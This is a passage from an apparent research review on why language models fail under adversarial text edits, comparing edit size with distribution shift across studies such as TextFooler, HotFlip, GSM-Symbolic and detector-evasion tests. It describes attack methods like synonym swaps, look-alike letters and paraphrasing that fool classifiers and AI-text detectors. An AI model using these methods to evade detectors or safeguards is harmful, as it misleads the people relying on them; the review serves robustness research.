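|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The attack's success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points on every dataset, almost entirely because of the similarity limits. When Morris and colleagues removed only the grammar check from the stricter attack, its success rate rose by less than two points. Without the limit on word similarity, it rose to between 53% and 87%.

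Hauser and colleagues found that a detail of TextFooler's design had the same effect as loose limits. After each swap, the attack compares the new text with the previous version instead of the original, so small changes can add up to a large one. Comparing the new text with the original at the same threshold reduced the attack's success rate against BERT from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp.

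Some of the successes lost in these falls may have been valid, because a high threshold also rejects good synonyms. Hauser and colleagues point out that the limits Morris and colleagues chose exclude many swaps that their own workers had accepted. The stricter success rates are therefore closer to a lower limit on how often valid attacks exist.

Tightening the limits also reduced the size of the edits and the number of candidate words. On short film reviews, the share of words changed in successful attacks fell from 18.9% to 11.1%, so edit size could explain part of the result. Within the same limits, a genetic algorithm that queried the model about 160 times as often raised the success rate only from 10.6% to 12.0%. The obstacle was evidently a shortage of permitted words rather than too little searching. But the experiment cannot show whether it matters that the permitted words preserve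 meaning, or only that there are few of them.

BERT still fails in some cases under the strict limits. It classified "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but changed its answer to positive when the attack replaced "film" with "films". The edited sentence is still negative, so change of meaning accounts for many reported failures of BERT, but not all of them.

### Which word changed

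One possible explanation for the surviving failures is that classifiers rely on individual words as signs of a particular label. Hauser and colleagues tested this by finding the class of training texts in which each word was relatively most common. On AG News, which has four topics, 67.3% of the words that TextFooler replaced were most common in the correct topic. Only 24.6% of their substitutes were, about the share expected for words unrelated to any topic, so the attack had mostly removed evidence for the correct topic. For BAE, the share fell from 52.7% to 9.3%, which suggests that it also added evidence for a wrong topic.

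BERT-Attack's substitutes on AG News were not especially rare in the training data, but their association with the correct topic fell from 65.9% to 22.9%. The attack succeeded on 79.4% of texts. The loss of topical words seems to explain this result better than unfamiliar wording does.

This evidence has the same base-rate problem as the evidence on word frequency. Synonyms of topical words may usually be less topical, and Hauser and colleagues did not measure the association for edits that failed to fool BERT. Jin and colleagues partly address this problem with their random-selection experiment, which showed that the choice of words matters even when edit size is fixed.

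### Robustness to linguistic phenomena

If an edit's effect on meaning is what matters, limits on the number or closeness of word swaps may be the wrong way to define robustness, as La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021) argue in *The King is Naked*. The usual definition, that no small edit may change the model's answer, comes from work on images, and they argue that it is both too strict and too narrow for text. It is too strict because it can require a model to treat "good" and "bad" alike, since the two words occur in similar contexts and many word representations therefore place them close together. It is too narrow because a model that handles every word swap in "the movie was good" may still fail on "an enjoyable thriller".

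They propose to define robustness over linguistic rules instead. A rule $R$ takes a text and generates variants that contain a particular phenomenon, such as negation or sarcasm, each with a known correct answer. If $p$ is the model's normal performance and $p'$ its performance on the variants $x'$, the model is robust to $R$ when

$$\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim R(x)}[\,p'\,] \geq p - \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a small tolerance. The variants can be of any length and share few words with the original. Their correct answers can also differ from the original's. Negation turns "the movie was good" into "the movie was not good", and a robust model has to change its answer. Under the usual definition, it would have to keep it.

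La Malfa and Kwiatkowska trained small networks of four designs on SST-2. All reached about 90% accuracy on ordinary test sentences but only 40% to 48% on generated sentences with simple negation, no better than guessing. They also trained some networks with a method that guarantees stable answers under small changes to the word representations. This method did not consistently improve accuracy on negation, mixed sentiment or sarcasm, and it lowered one design's accuracy on mixed sentiment from 47% to below 30%. BERT did much better, with 79.3% on negation and 69.7% on mixed sentiment.

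The small networks had only about 40,000 parameters, so their results illustrate the definition but are weak evidence about later models. The definition is also harder to apply than an edit budget, which a machine can easily check, because someone has to supply the correct answer for every variant. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska did this by writing sentence templates with fixed labels, which limits the test to phenomena that fit a template.

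In *Are Language Models Agnostic to Linguistically Grounded Perturbations?*, Ghosh, Dabre and Bhattacharyya (2024) attacked four models with 110 to 278 million parameters in 12 Indian languages. Each attack changed one character in each word it altered. One attack replaced letters with similar-sounding ones, such as a short vowel with the matching long vowel. Another used similar-looking letters, and a third used random letters of the same type, vowel for vowel or consonant for consonant.

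Three attacks on IndicBERTv2 made edits of almost the same size, altering 17% to 18% of the words in a sentiment test, but they reduced its accuracy by different amounts. Accuracy fell from 93.7% to 46.2% with look-alike letters, to 27.6% with sound-alike letters and to 19.4% with random letters.

Ghosh and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of candidates, since the random attack has many more letters to choose from than attacks limited to letters that look or sound alike. Changes in meaning may also have contributed. In a check with 50 Bengali sentences, native speakers' accuracy fell by 30 points after random changes, 14 after look-alike changes and 9 after sound-alike ones. Some of the random attack's extra successes were therefore probably on texts that people couldn't classify either. The pattern was less clear in Hindi, where look-alike letters confused people slightly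 more than random ones, and the speakers listened to the sound-alike versions instead of reading them.

### Oversensitivity and failure to react

The definition by La Malfa and Kwiatkowska covers two opposite kinds of error. Let $y(x)$ be the correct answer for a text $x$, and suppose that the model answered the original correctly. A model is oversensitive if an edit changes its answer but not the correct one:

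$$f(x') \neq f(x), \qquad y(x') = y(x)$$

It fails to react if an edit changes the correct answer but not the model's:

$$f(x') = f(x), \qquad y(x') \neq y(x)$$

Adversarial examples in the usual sense are cases of oversensitivity. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, describes a model that wrote correct code for a function named "remove_lowercase" but failed when the name became "removeLowercase" and its description changed in equally trivial ways. Attacks that look only for changed answers cannot find cases where a model fails to react to a change in meaning, and training a model to ignore small edits might make such cases more common.

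One system can make both errors, as *AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021) documents for programs that grade essays. Two experienced raters judged how the scores of altered essays should have changed. For edits that the programs had largely ignored, the raters almost always agreed that the score should fall, often because they could no longer understand the essay. For edits to which the programs had overreacted, the raters recommended only a small reduction.

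### Changed programming problems

Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, tested large language models for both kinds of error. They took 50 problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, and altered each description in up to ten cumulative steps. There were three kinds of edit:

- Deletion removed a tenth of the words at each step.
- Jargon replaced an ordinary word with an obscure technical one, such as "characters" with "phonemes".
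- Reversal changed one word at each step so that the task itself changed, for example from "max" to "min".

Ismailov and Asanova used Claude Sonnet 4 to choose the words for the jargon and reversal edits. Each altered problem came in two versions, one with the original function name, which often describes the task, and one with the name replaced by "solved". Six models wrote solutions: GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and three reasoning models, which reason at length before answering (o4-mini-high, Claude Sonnet 4 in thinking mode and Gemini 2.5 Pro). To save money, they ran the reasoning models only on the jargon and reversal problems with the function name replaced.

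They ran all 11,853 solutions on the tests for the original problems. A program that passes still solves the original task. The table shows the typical pass rates.

| Edit | Passed, function name kept | Passed, function name replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 85% | 65% |
| Jargon | 56% | 46% |
| Reversal | 46% | 34% |

According to the paper, models given the function name still passed about 85% of the time after 90% of the description was deleted, hardly worse than their 85% to 92% on the unaltered problems. However, the amount deleted is uncertain, because the method section describes removing 10% of the remaining words at each step, and ten such steps would remove only about 65%.

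Reversals changed far less text but had a much larger effect. Even so, only 54% of the programs stopped passing the original tests, which Ismailov and Asanova count as adapting to the new task. This figure averages over one to ten reversals. By the tenth reversal, pass rates had fallen below 30% for most of the models without extended reasoning. The reasoning models were no better at noticing changes. On jargon, they returned to the original solution 4 percentage points more often than the others, but on reversals the difference was not significant.

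The contrast between deletion and reversal is strong evidence that the number of changed words is a poor guide to a model's behaviour. After deletion, replacing one function name also lowered the pass rate by about 20 points, a larger drop than deletion caused when the name was kept. It is less clear which of these behaviours are errors. A programmer who saw only a descriptive function name and a few surviving words might also guess the standard task. A reader who saw "non-space phonemes" in a problem about splitting text might reasonably assume the phrase was a mistake and split the text at the spaces, as all six models did.

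Ismailov and Asanova then looked for features of the edits that predicted whether a program passed. They compared nine features between passing and failing programs using Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

For deletion, the best predictors were measures of edit size, including Levenshtein distance and the share of content words lost, with $d$ around 0.30. Programs stopped solving the original task more often when more text was deleted. For jargon, the best predictor was a composite score of semantic change, with $d$ at −0.61. Programs passed the original tests more often when the jargon changed the description's meaning more, as if the models ignored terms that made no sense in context. For reversals, $d$ was again negative for the composite score, at −0.40, but positive for content words lost and another measure of semantic distance.

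So edit size mattered most only where the edit consisted of removing text. This fits the view that the effect of an edit depends on its kind, but the analysis can't support much more. The edits were cumulative, so most of the features grew together from step to step. The paper also describes the sign of $d$ in opposite ways in a footnote and a figure caption, and only the footnote matches the explanations in the text. For reversals, two measures meant to capture semantic change point in opposite directions, so at least one is unreliable for such edits.

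Failing the original tests also does not show that a model solved the changed problem. Some of the 54% may be broken programs, and nobody checked the rest against the new task. A changed problem may still be compatible with the original tests, in which case passing them is not an error. Ismailov and Asanova acknowledge both points. The problems are also public, and the models may have memorised the solutions in training, which would make them more likely to solve the original problem instead of the changed one than if they had never seen it.

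A broader test that did not rely on the original answers alone had similar results. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) tests o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and the small open model Phi-4-mini on 4,473 variants of 100 school mathematics problems. All four models handled surface changes to the text well but conflicting instructions badly. They reliably refused to answer questions that lacked essential information, but not questions with an impossible premise.

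### Failures without a change of meaning

Other recent results are harder to explain on this view. The quotation marks that Romanou and colleagues put around prompts didn't change the prompts' meaning, yet they sharply lowered some models' accuracy. *perturber* (Tran, 2026), which describes a software tool for making such edits, reports similar failures on school science questions. A doubled space, a typo or a swap of two easily confused words was enough to turn a correct answer into a wrong one, although an AI judge rated each altered question as equivalent to the original.

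Tran selected these twelve cases as illustrations, so they don't show how common the problem is. Average accuracy may hide it. Swapping easily confused words changed about fifty of each model's answers but left its overall score almost unchanged, because the edit corrected some errors while causing others.

Across 313 pairs of texts, Tran also found a rank correlation of −0.37 between edit distance and the judge's verdict that the meaning was the same. Larger edits were somewhat more likely to change the meaning, but edit size predicted this only weakly.

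Some apparent oversensitivity may come from unclear instructions. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) compares minimal prompts, which barely state the task, with prompts that give full instructions. Performance varied across wordings by 20% to 30% with minimal prompts but by only 2% to 3% with full ones. If a prompt doesn't specify the task, two wordings that look equivalent to a researcher may not be, so answering them differently isn't clearly a mistake. Unclear instructions can't explain sensitivity to the quotation marks or the doubled space, because those edits don't change how clear the instructions are.

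A model's internal activity also does not neatly separate changes of meaning from changes of wording. In an experiment in *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026), edits that changed the meaning altered the geometry of a model's internal representations more than superficial control edits did. But rewrites that preserved the meaning also altered the geometry strongly, sometimes more than the edits that changed the meaning. A large internal shift therefore does not show that an edit has changed the correct answer.

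## Studies that separate edit size from distribution shift

Edit size and distribution shift are confounded because they usually rise together. If failures increase with both, either could be the cause. To separate them, researchers need some texts in which many changes cause little shift and others in which a few changes cause a large shift.

### A two-by-two design

The simplest design sorts edited texts into four groups, by whether few or many words changed and whether the shift was small or large. For example, replacing six words of a review with common synonyms that suit the context would be a large edit with a small shift, while replacing one word with a rare word that never follows the word before it would be a small edit with a large shift. The experimenter has to choose the edits without querying the model, whereas TextFooler and similar attacks choose edits by querying it.

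The figures in this table are invented. They show how many of 1,000 edited texts a model got wrong.

| | Small shift | Large shift | All texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few words changed | 40 of 400 (10%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 90 of 500 (18%) |
| Many words changed | 10 of 100 (10%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 210 of 500 (42%) |

Among texts with the same shift, the number of changed words makes no difference to the failure rate. The rate in the right-hand column rises from 18% for small edits to 42% for large ones only because 80% of the large edits also caused a large shift, compared with 20% of the small ones.

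A regression does the same comparison with an equation. Let $e$ be 1 if many words changed and 0 otherwise, and let $s$ be 1 if the shift was large and 0 otherwise. With edit size as the only predictor, the best fit to the invented data is

$$\Pr(\text{wrong}) = 0.18 + 0.24\,e$$

and with both predictors it is

$$\Pr(\text{wrong}) = 0.10 + 0\,e + 0.40\,s$$

The 0.24 in the first equation is the effect of shift (0.40) times the difference between how often large and small edits caused a large shift ($0.80 - 0.20$). Swapping the labels "edit size" and "shift" in the table would give the opposite conclusion, so a correlation between edit size and failure fits either explanation.

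Real data would also exaggerate the effect of edit size, because researchers can count changed words exactly but can only estimate shift. Suppose the measure of shift puts each text in the wrong column 20% of the time. Among the texts it labels as small shifts, the failure rate would then be about 12% for small edits and 30% for large ones, even though edit size has no effect. If edit size still appeared to have some influence in a regression that controlled for shift, that would therefore be weak evidence that it matters, unless the measure of shift was accurate.

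No published study appears to have run this regression on failures from several attacks. Papers that introduce attacks often report both quantities, but as measures of quality. *Frauds Bargain Attack* (2023), for example, reports the share of modified words and the perplexity of the modified text alongside the success rate. *GSM-SEM* (2026) relates accuracy to only one predictor, similarity in meaning. Models generally did worse on rewritten school mathematics problems that were less similar in meaning to the originals, even though the numbers and the required calculations stayed the same. The less similar versions may also have had more words changed.

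Ismailov and Asanova came closer to separating edit size from distribution shift with their altered programming problems, but they compared nine features of the edits one at a time. Their step-by-step results show that performance need not fall steadily as edits get larger. The first jargon word lowered pass rates by 25 to 35 percentage points, while later ones had much less effect.

Mozes and colleagues, as well as Nguyen and Luu, used random synonym swaps as controls for edit size, and the DA³ attack fooled BERT with texts close to its training data. None of these experiments varied edit size and distribution shift independently.

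### Equal edits to stable and fragile texts

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SALMAN*, held edit size fixed and compared texts that they expected to be stable with texts that they expected to be fragile. To predict which were which, they took two vectors for each text, one from the model's first layer and one from its last, and linked each text to its nearest neighbours. For two neighbouring texts $p$ and $q$, they calculated how much the model stretches the distance between them:

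$$\gamma(p,q) = \frac{d_{\text{last}}(p,q)}{d_{\text{first}}(p,q)}$$

A text's score is the average of $\gamma^3 + \gamma^{-3}$ over its neighbours. If the model leaves a distance unchanged, $\gamma$ is 1 and the sum is 2, its lowest possible value. Doubling or halving the distance raises the sum to about 8. A high score means the model stretches or shrinks the distances between the text and its neighbours.

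Cheng and colleagues edited the 1% of texts with the lowest scores and the 1% with the highest by deleting, inserting and swapping words or characters, keeping the Levenshtein distance the same for both groups. They measured the cosine similarity between the model's output vectors before and after the edit. For BERT on film-review sentences, the similarity was 0.991 for the stable texts and 0.871 for the fragile ones. For Llama-2-7B, it was 0.987 and 0.916. The output vectors changed more for the fragile texts in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, though sometimes only slightly.

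This is evidence against edit size as a full explanation, but it doesn't support distribution shift. The score describes how a model treats the area around the original text before any edit and involves no comparison with the training data, so an ordinary text can have a high score. The experiment instead suggests that vulnerability depends on how sensitive the model is to the particular text under attack, which both explanations leave out.

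The experiment measured how far vectors moved, not whether answers became wrong. Some agreement between the score and the movement was likely from the start, because the score uses the last layer, where the movement appears. A training experiment provides a link to errors. When Cheng and colleagues gave fragile texts more weight in an existing robust training method, RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 37.7% to 41.2% on adversarial film-review sentences and from 35.5% to 40.8% on adversarial text pairs from RTE.

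### Adding a single word

Edits of the same size can also change a model's accuracy by very different amounts. In *Prompt PerturbAItions*, Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) added one word to the end of each of 900 questions on science, mathematics and other academic subjects. The word was polite ("please"), random ("giraffe") or an insult of varying strength. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

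| Model | No added word | Polite | Random | Highly toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 64.7 | 63.3 | 60.3 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1 | 59.9 | 45.9 | 46.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.9 | 32.3 | 30.4 | 30.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 28.7 | 24.6 | 25.1 | 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 26.0 | 24.8 | 19.5 | 22.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.4 | 19.9 | 15.7 | 15.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11.1 | 11.8 | 10.0 | 11.8 |

Gemini lost 13 points of accuracy when the extra word was random and none when it was polite, so the number of added words can't explain the difference. Distribution shift is a natural explanation, since questions end in "please" far more often than in "giraffe". But Shimgekar and colleagues did not measure how improbable each word made the question, and Llama-3-8B lost slightly more accuracy with polite words than with random ones.

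Their regressions don't fill this gap, because edit size never varied and the regressions include no measure of how far the question had shifted. Separate mixed-effects regressions, which can allow for repeated measurements of the same items, were fitted to three outcomes: accuracy, entropy (how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible answers) and the perplexity of the model's response, not of the question. The predictors were the model, the toxicity of the added word, the length of the question and the rarity of the correct answer.

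Adding a more toxic word was associated with slightly lower accuracy and higher entropy on all three tests. Accuracy was also lower on questions with rarer answers, which fits the idea that models do worse on what they have rarely seen. But the added word doesn't change how rare the answer is, so answer rarity can't explain why some added words lower accuracy more than others.

The word's position also mattered. For the open models, inserting it in the middle of the question was the most consistently harmful and reduced accuracy by 6% to 20% of its original value, even with mild insults. A word in the middle breaks one familiar word pair and creates two new ones, whereas a word at either end creates only one. Unfamiliar pairs could therefore explain the result, but an interrupted phrase may also be harder to understand.

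All these figures come from models that were limited to single-token answers. When Shimgekar and colleagues let the models answer freely, the effects were smaller and mostly not statistically significant. Some of the losses therefore probably depend on forcing an immediate answer, which is especially restrictive for mathematics problems that take several steps.

They also examined which internal features responded to the added words in three small models. In examples from one question per test, responses to polite words reached 16.5, while responses to highly toxic words reached at most 12.6. An added word can therefore produce a strong internal response without doing much harm.

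### Different words at the same positions

In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) come closest to filling one row of the two-by-two table. They altered 300 Wikipedia passages with an attack called HotFlip, which picks positions at random and uses the model's gradients to find replacement tokens that make the text less probable under the model. As a control, they put random tokens at the same positions, so both versions had the same number of changed tokens.

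They measured surprise as the logarithm of perplexity, which was 3.92 for GPT-2 on unaltered passages. They also had the model continue the original and altered versions of each passage, and calculated the Levenshtein distance between the two outputs on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. The table shows the results for GPT-2.

| Edit | Share of tokens or words selected | Log perplexity | Change in output |
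|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 5% | 4.81 | 0.18 |
| HotFlip | 5% | 5.38 | 0.25 |
| Synonyms | 30% | 5.43 | 0.42 |
| Random tokens | 30% | 8.52 | 0.57 |
| HotFlip | 30% | 11.03 | 0.64 |

HotFlip raised surprise and changed the output more than random tokens did, at both rates and in all six models tested, which had up to about 1.5 billion parameters. The attack was optimized to raise surprise, not to change the output, so the larger change in output is some of the clearest evidence that distribution shift matters when edit size is fixed. The comparison is imperfect because a gradient-guided search may find tokens that disrupt the model for reasons other than distribution shift.

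The figures also allow a rough comparison of different edit sizes at about the same shift. HotFlip at 5% and synonyms at 30% produced almost the same perplexity, but synonyms changed the output much more. Edit size may therefore matter too, although the two kinds of edit differ in more than their number. Neither comparison involves right and wrong answers. A different continuation of a Wikipedia passage isn't necessarily a mistake, and random tokens often destroy the meaning.

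Chan and colleagues applied six kinds of edit, whose ranking by log perplexity differed from their ranking by output change. At a rate of 30%, random tokens raised log perplexity the most, to 8.57 in the main experiment, but random characters changed the output the most, by 0.88 compared with 0.58 for random tokens. However, the rates are not equivalent, because replacing 30% of characters alters about 83% of five-letter words.

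Perplexity can fall as an edit grows. When the share of random characters rose from 30% to 50%, GPT-2's log perplexity fell from 7.21 to 6.73, while the change in output rose from 0.88 to 0.93. Heavily garbled text breaks into many short tokens, which may be easier to predict than pieces of whole words. If perplexity were the only measure of shift in a regression, the more damaged text would be scored as closer to the training data.

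Measurements inside GPT-2 don't place the edits on a single scale either. Chan and colleagues compared the model's activity on clean and altered passages layer by layer, and found the lowest similarity for random characters and typos and relatively high similarity for shuffled words. Some of the difference arises because misspelled words split into more tokens, which misaligns the positions being compared. They also estimated how many independent directions the activity varied in. At higher edit rates, typos and random characters lowered this number in the early layers, while random tokens raised it more than any other edit.

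### Rewritten search queries

In other experiments, edits made the text less surprising but still did harm. In *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025) studied systems that search a collection of documents and pass the results to a language model. They had GPT-4o rewrite the search queries to add redundant information, make the tone more formal, or make the meaning more ambiguous. They also made versions with typos in 10% or 25% of the words.

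Rewritten queries had lower average perplexity under GPT-2 Large than the originals, and queries with typos had higher perplexity. The table shows the percentage of relevant material that appeared in the first five search results for general questions (NQ) and biomedical ones (BioASQ). BGE is a neural network that compares the meanings of queries and documents, and BM25 is a formula that scores documents by the query words they contain.

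| Search method and test | Original | Redundant | Formal | Ambiguous | 10% typos | 25% typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE, NQ | 64.6 | 55.1 | 61.7 | 51.6 | 50.0 | 34.4 |
| BM25, NQ | 35.9 | 23.6 | 32.8 | 23.6 | 25.9 | 17.1 |
| BGE, BioASQ | 36.1 | 33.0 | 34.8 | 30.2 | 30.4 | 27.8 |
| BM25, BioASQ | 45.2 | 25.0 | 37.9 | 33.4 | 35.9 | 29.9 |

Perçin and colleagues conclude that unnatural wording does not account for the losses. This holds for the rewritten queries, which did worse than the originals despite having lower perplexity, but it is too strong for the typos. Typos raised perplexity, and the 25% rate was the most harmful condition in ten of the twelve combinations of search method and test. However, the higher rate also involved more edits, so the typo results can't separate the effect of unnatural wording from that of edit size.

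Edit size doesn't predict which rewrites do more harm either. In one example, the redundant version expanded an eight-word question about the Cannes film festival to 42 words, while the ambiguous version, "When might the Cannes Film Festival be held?", was a much smaller change. Yet ambiguity harmed BGE more than redundancy did on all three tests.

Some of that harm probably reflects lost information, since Perçin and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to make the question "unclear to answer". They also measured how similar in meaning the altered queries were to the originals. Redundant queries were the least similar, but ambiguous queries and those with 25% typos often did worse, so measured similarity alone doesn't explain the ranking.

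Perplexity under GPT-2 may also be the wrong measure of shift for these systems. BGE learned from different data than GPT-2, and BM25 does not learn how to interpret queries from examples. A simpler explanation for BM25's losses is that a misspelled word no longer matches the right documents and an added word can match the wrong ones.

The effect of typos also depended on the language model's other input. Models performed substantially worse with typos when they answered from memory, but they mostly recovered from a 10% typo rate when they also received the correct documents. The edit and its effect on the query's perplexity were the same in both cases.

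### Paraphrases and look-alike letters

Detectors of AI-written text are another case where the larger shift isn't always more harmful. In *DETECTRL-X*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested twelve detectors on text in eight languages from four commercial language models. One attack replaced letters in 15% of the words with near-identical letters from other alphabets. Another used a model to paraphrase the text, which presumably changed a larger share of the words.

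The average log-likelihood of the AI-written text under a language model was −1.83 before the attacks, −4.20 after paraphrasing, and −5.71 after letter substitution. Lower values mean that the text is less probable. Paraphrasing probably changed more words than letter substitution did, but it caused a smaller shift.

Some detectors were more vulnerable to paraphrasing and others to character-level changes. The two classifiers that Wu and colleagues had fine-tuned on examples fell from F1 scores of almost 100% on ordinary test data to 77.3% and 73.4% on paraphrased text, but only to 97.9% and 98.3% after character-level changes. The other ten detectors all scored lower after character-level changes than after paraphrasing, although the difference was less than half a point for two of them. One that uses only log-likelihood fell from 66.9% to 33.0% on paraphrased text and to 26.8% after character-level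 changes.

Each of those scores combines four attacks of one type. A separate comparison of the individual attacks averaged F1 scores over four detectors and found the lowest average, 39%, under the paraphrasing attack described above. Paraphrasing reduced average F1 more than letter substitution did, although it lowered likelihood less.

The direction of the change may matter more than its size. Wu and colleagues trained the paraphrasing model on paired AI-written and human-written texts, so it probably learned to remove the features that the fine-tuned classifiers rely on. Letter substitution made the text much stranger but left 85% of the words intact.

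The detector that uses only log-likelihood instead classifies text as human-written if its log-likelihood is below about −2.00. Both attacks pushed the average far below that threshold. Once a text is misclassified this way, lowering its log-likelihood further doesn't change the result.

People's judgments of how strong an edit is don't follow these measures closely either. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) found that human ratings of altered questions and altered reasoning were mostly uncorrelated with the change in surprisal, which measures how improbable the wording is, and with a standard measure of distance in meaning. Ratings from a language model given the task and the rating criteria matched the human ratings better.

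### Counting individual failures

An explanation of adversarial vulnerability has to predict when an edit turns a correct answer wrong, so a regression on edit size and distribution shift should also use those failures as its outcome. Average accuracy can hide them, as it did for the word swaps Tran tested. In an invented example, a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, and an edit breaks 25 correct answers and repairs 25 wrong ones. Accuracy stays at 70%, so a regression with average accuracy as its outcome would find no effect, even though the edit broke 3.6% of the correct answers.

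Tran's examples also show why token count would be a poor substitute for either edit size or distribution shift. Doubling a space made the token sequence longer, while swapping two easily confused words left its length unchanged, yet both edits caused errors. Tran does not say which property of the edits caused the errors.

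## Which training distribution, and measured how

A regression on edit size and distribution shift needs a measure of how far each text is from the training data. For a small classifier, researchers can at least identify that data. A large language model learns from several datasets, and an input can be common in one and almost absent from another.

### Several training distributions in one model

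In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a vast collection of web pages, books and code. Developers then train it on a much smaller set of examples to teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The pretraining text may also include questions and answers from public benchmarks. These make up a tiny part of the whole, but a model that has memorised them can answer by recall, which may depend on the exact wording of the question.

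Whether one misspelled word in a public exam question counts as a distribution shift depends on what the researcher compares the question with. Misspellings are common on the web, so the question is ordinary by the standard of pretraining data. They are probably rarer in the examples used for instruction training, and the misspelled version of this particular question may never have appeared anywhere.

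This may explain why a few typos lowered Llama's exam accuracy so much in Suresh and colleagues' tests, even though its training data probably contained many typos. GPT-4o mini's results give some support to the idea that typos disrupt recall. With typos in 75% of words, the model lost 16% of its original accuracy on the ordinary exam, but only 9% on the version that excludes questions models might have seen. But the two exams contain different questions, which could also explain the gap.

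Suresh and colleagues suggest that the adversarial prompts in their study have content that is ordinary for the pretrained model but may be rare in safety training examples. If so, a measure based on pretraining text could rate such a prompt as entirely normal.

The energy score for Llama relies on a sparse autoencoder that learned from one million conversations between people and chatbots which internal features are typical. A high score therefore means that a text is unusual compared with those conversations, which are not a sample of Llama's pretraining text or its safety training.

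### Arithmetic problems with new numbers

If a model has memorised a text, changing a single number in it could be a large shift. The best-known test of this uses GSM8K, a public collection of about 8,500 school mathematics problems. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the problems into templates and generated 50 variants of each by changing the names and numbers. They tested 25 models and reported that accuracy was consistently lower on the variants than on the originals. They took this as evidence that the models had not learned to reason logically.

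These variants are not strictly adversarial examples, because the new numbers change the correct answer, so a model that returned the memorised answer would be failing to react to the edit. But the test does separate distance from typical text and distance from memorised text. A problem with a new name and two new numbers is just as typical of English and of school mathematics as the original, but it no longer matches the memorised text.

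*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) questioned whether the decline was real. The comparison uses only 100 original problems. If a model answers 85 of them correctly, the standard error is about 3.6 percentage points, so a drop of a few points could easily be due to chance. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025) had already used the 2024 paper to illustrate why such studies need confidence intervals and hypothesis tests.

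Długosz and colleagues also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals, which could make the arithmetic harder. To separate the two explanations, they reran 20 of the models, all with downloadable weights, and fitted a regression to each one's answers:

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + u_t + \beta_1 V + \beta_2 \gamma$$

Here $p$ is the probability of a correct answer, and $u_t$ lets each template $t$ have its own difficulty. $V$ is 1 for a variant and 0 for an original. The last predictor, $\gamma$, is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers written as digits in the problem, so a problem containing 10 and 1,000 has a $\gamma$ of $1 + 3 = 4$. If the models had relied on memorised text, $\beta_1$ should be negative even after the regression accounts for the size of the numbers.

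Without $\gamma$ in the equation, accuracy changed significantly for only 8 of the 20 models. With $\gamma$ added, the change was no longer significant for four of those eight. Changing the prompt had a similar effect. Each prompt began with eight solved examples, and Długosz and colleagues rewrote the solutions in four other styles, two in words and two as computer code. For five of the eight models, the difference between originals and variants was no longer significant in any of the four styles. If the models had only memorised the original problems, it is not obvious why new example solutions would close the gap, unless the unfamiliar format also interfered with recall.

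Losing significance does not show that an effect is zero, so memorisation may still have contributed. It is also unclear which explanation the effect of larger numbers supports, because larger numbers make the arithmetic harder but, as Długosz and colleagues note, are also likely to be rarer in the training data.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also added a clause that was supposed to be irrelevant to each problem, and accuracy fell much further. GPT-4o dropped from 94.9% to 63.0%. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reports a new test with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original problems with added clauses were never released, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 problems. The drop was almost the same as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then kept only the 117 clauses it judged irrelevant. It rejected, for example, a clause stating that some of a player's three-point baskets had later turned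 out to be two-pointers, a correction that a careful reader might well include in the calculation. On the remaining problems, the models lost at most 2 points, and none of the drops was statistically distinguishable from zero.

Irrelevant and ambiguous clauses make a text differ equally from any memorised version, so the models' errors seem to have depended on what the clause meant. The test can't rule out an effect of memorisation, though, because the clauses were added to problems whose numbers had already changed.

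### Numeric remapping

In *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (June 2026), Barker, Lakha and colleagues altered problems from GSM8K and from MAWPS and MultiArith, two collections of shorter, more uniform problems. They avoided large numbers, changed as little of the text as possible, and used only problems that GPT-OSS, an open model with 120 billion parameters, had answered correctly.

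1. GPT-OSS writes the solution as a formula with named quantities, and a program checks that the formula gives the known answer.
2. GPT-OSS proposes new values within limits, for example that a number of people must be whole. The program puts them into the formula to calculate the new answer.
3. GPT-OSS lists the exact phrases that need to change. The program replaces those phrases and leaves the rest of the text alone.
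4. An automatic check discards any problem in which an old number survives or the text doesn't match the formula.

In one GSM8K problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. If $a$ is the number for April and $d$ is the divisor, the total is $a + a/d$, or $48 + 48/2 = 72$. The altered version has 30 friends and "a fifth as many", which gives $30 + 30/5 = 36$. The Levenshtein distance between the two versions is three words, in a 31-word problem. $\gamma$ falls from 1.68 to 1.48, so by that measure the new problem is slightly easier.

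The table shows the percentage of altered problems that each model answered correctly.

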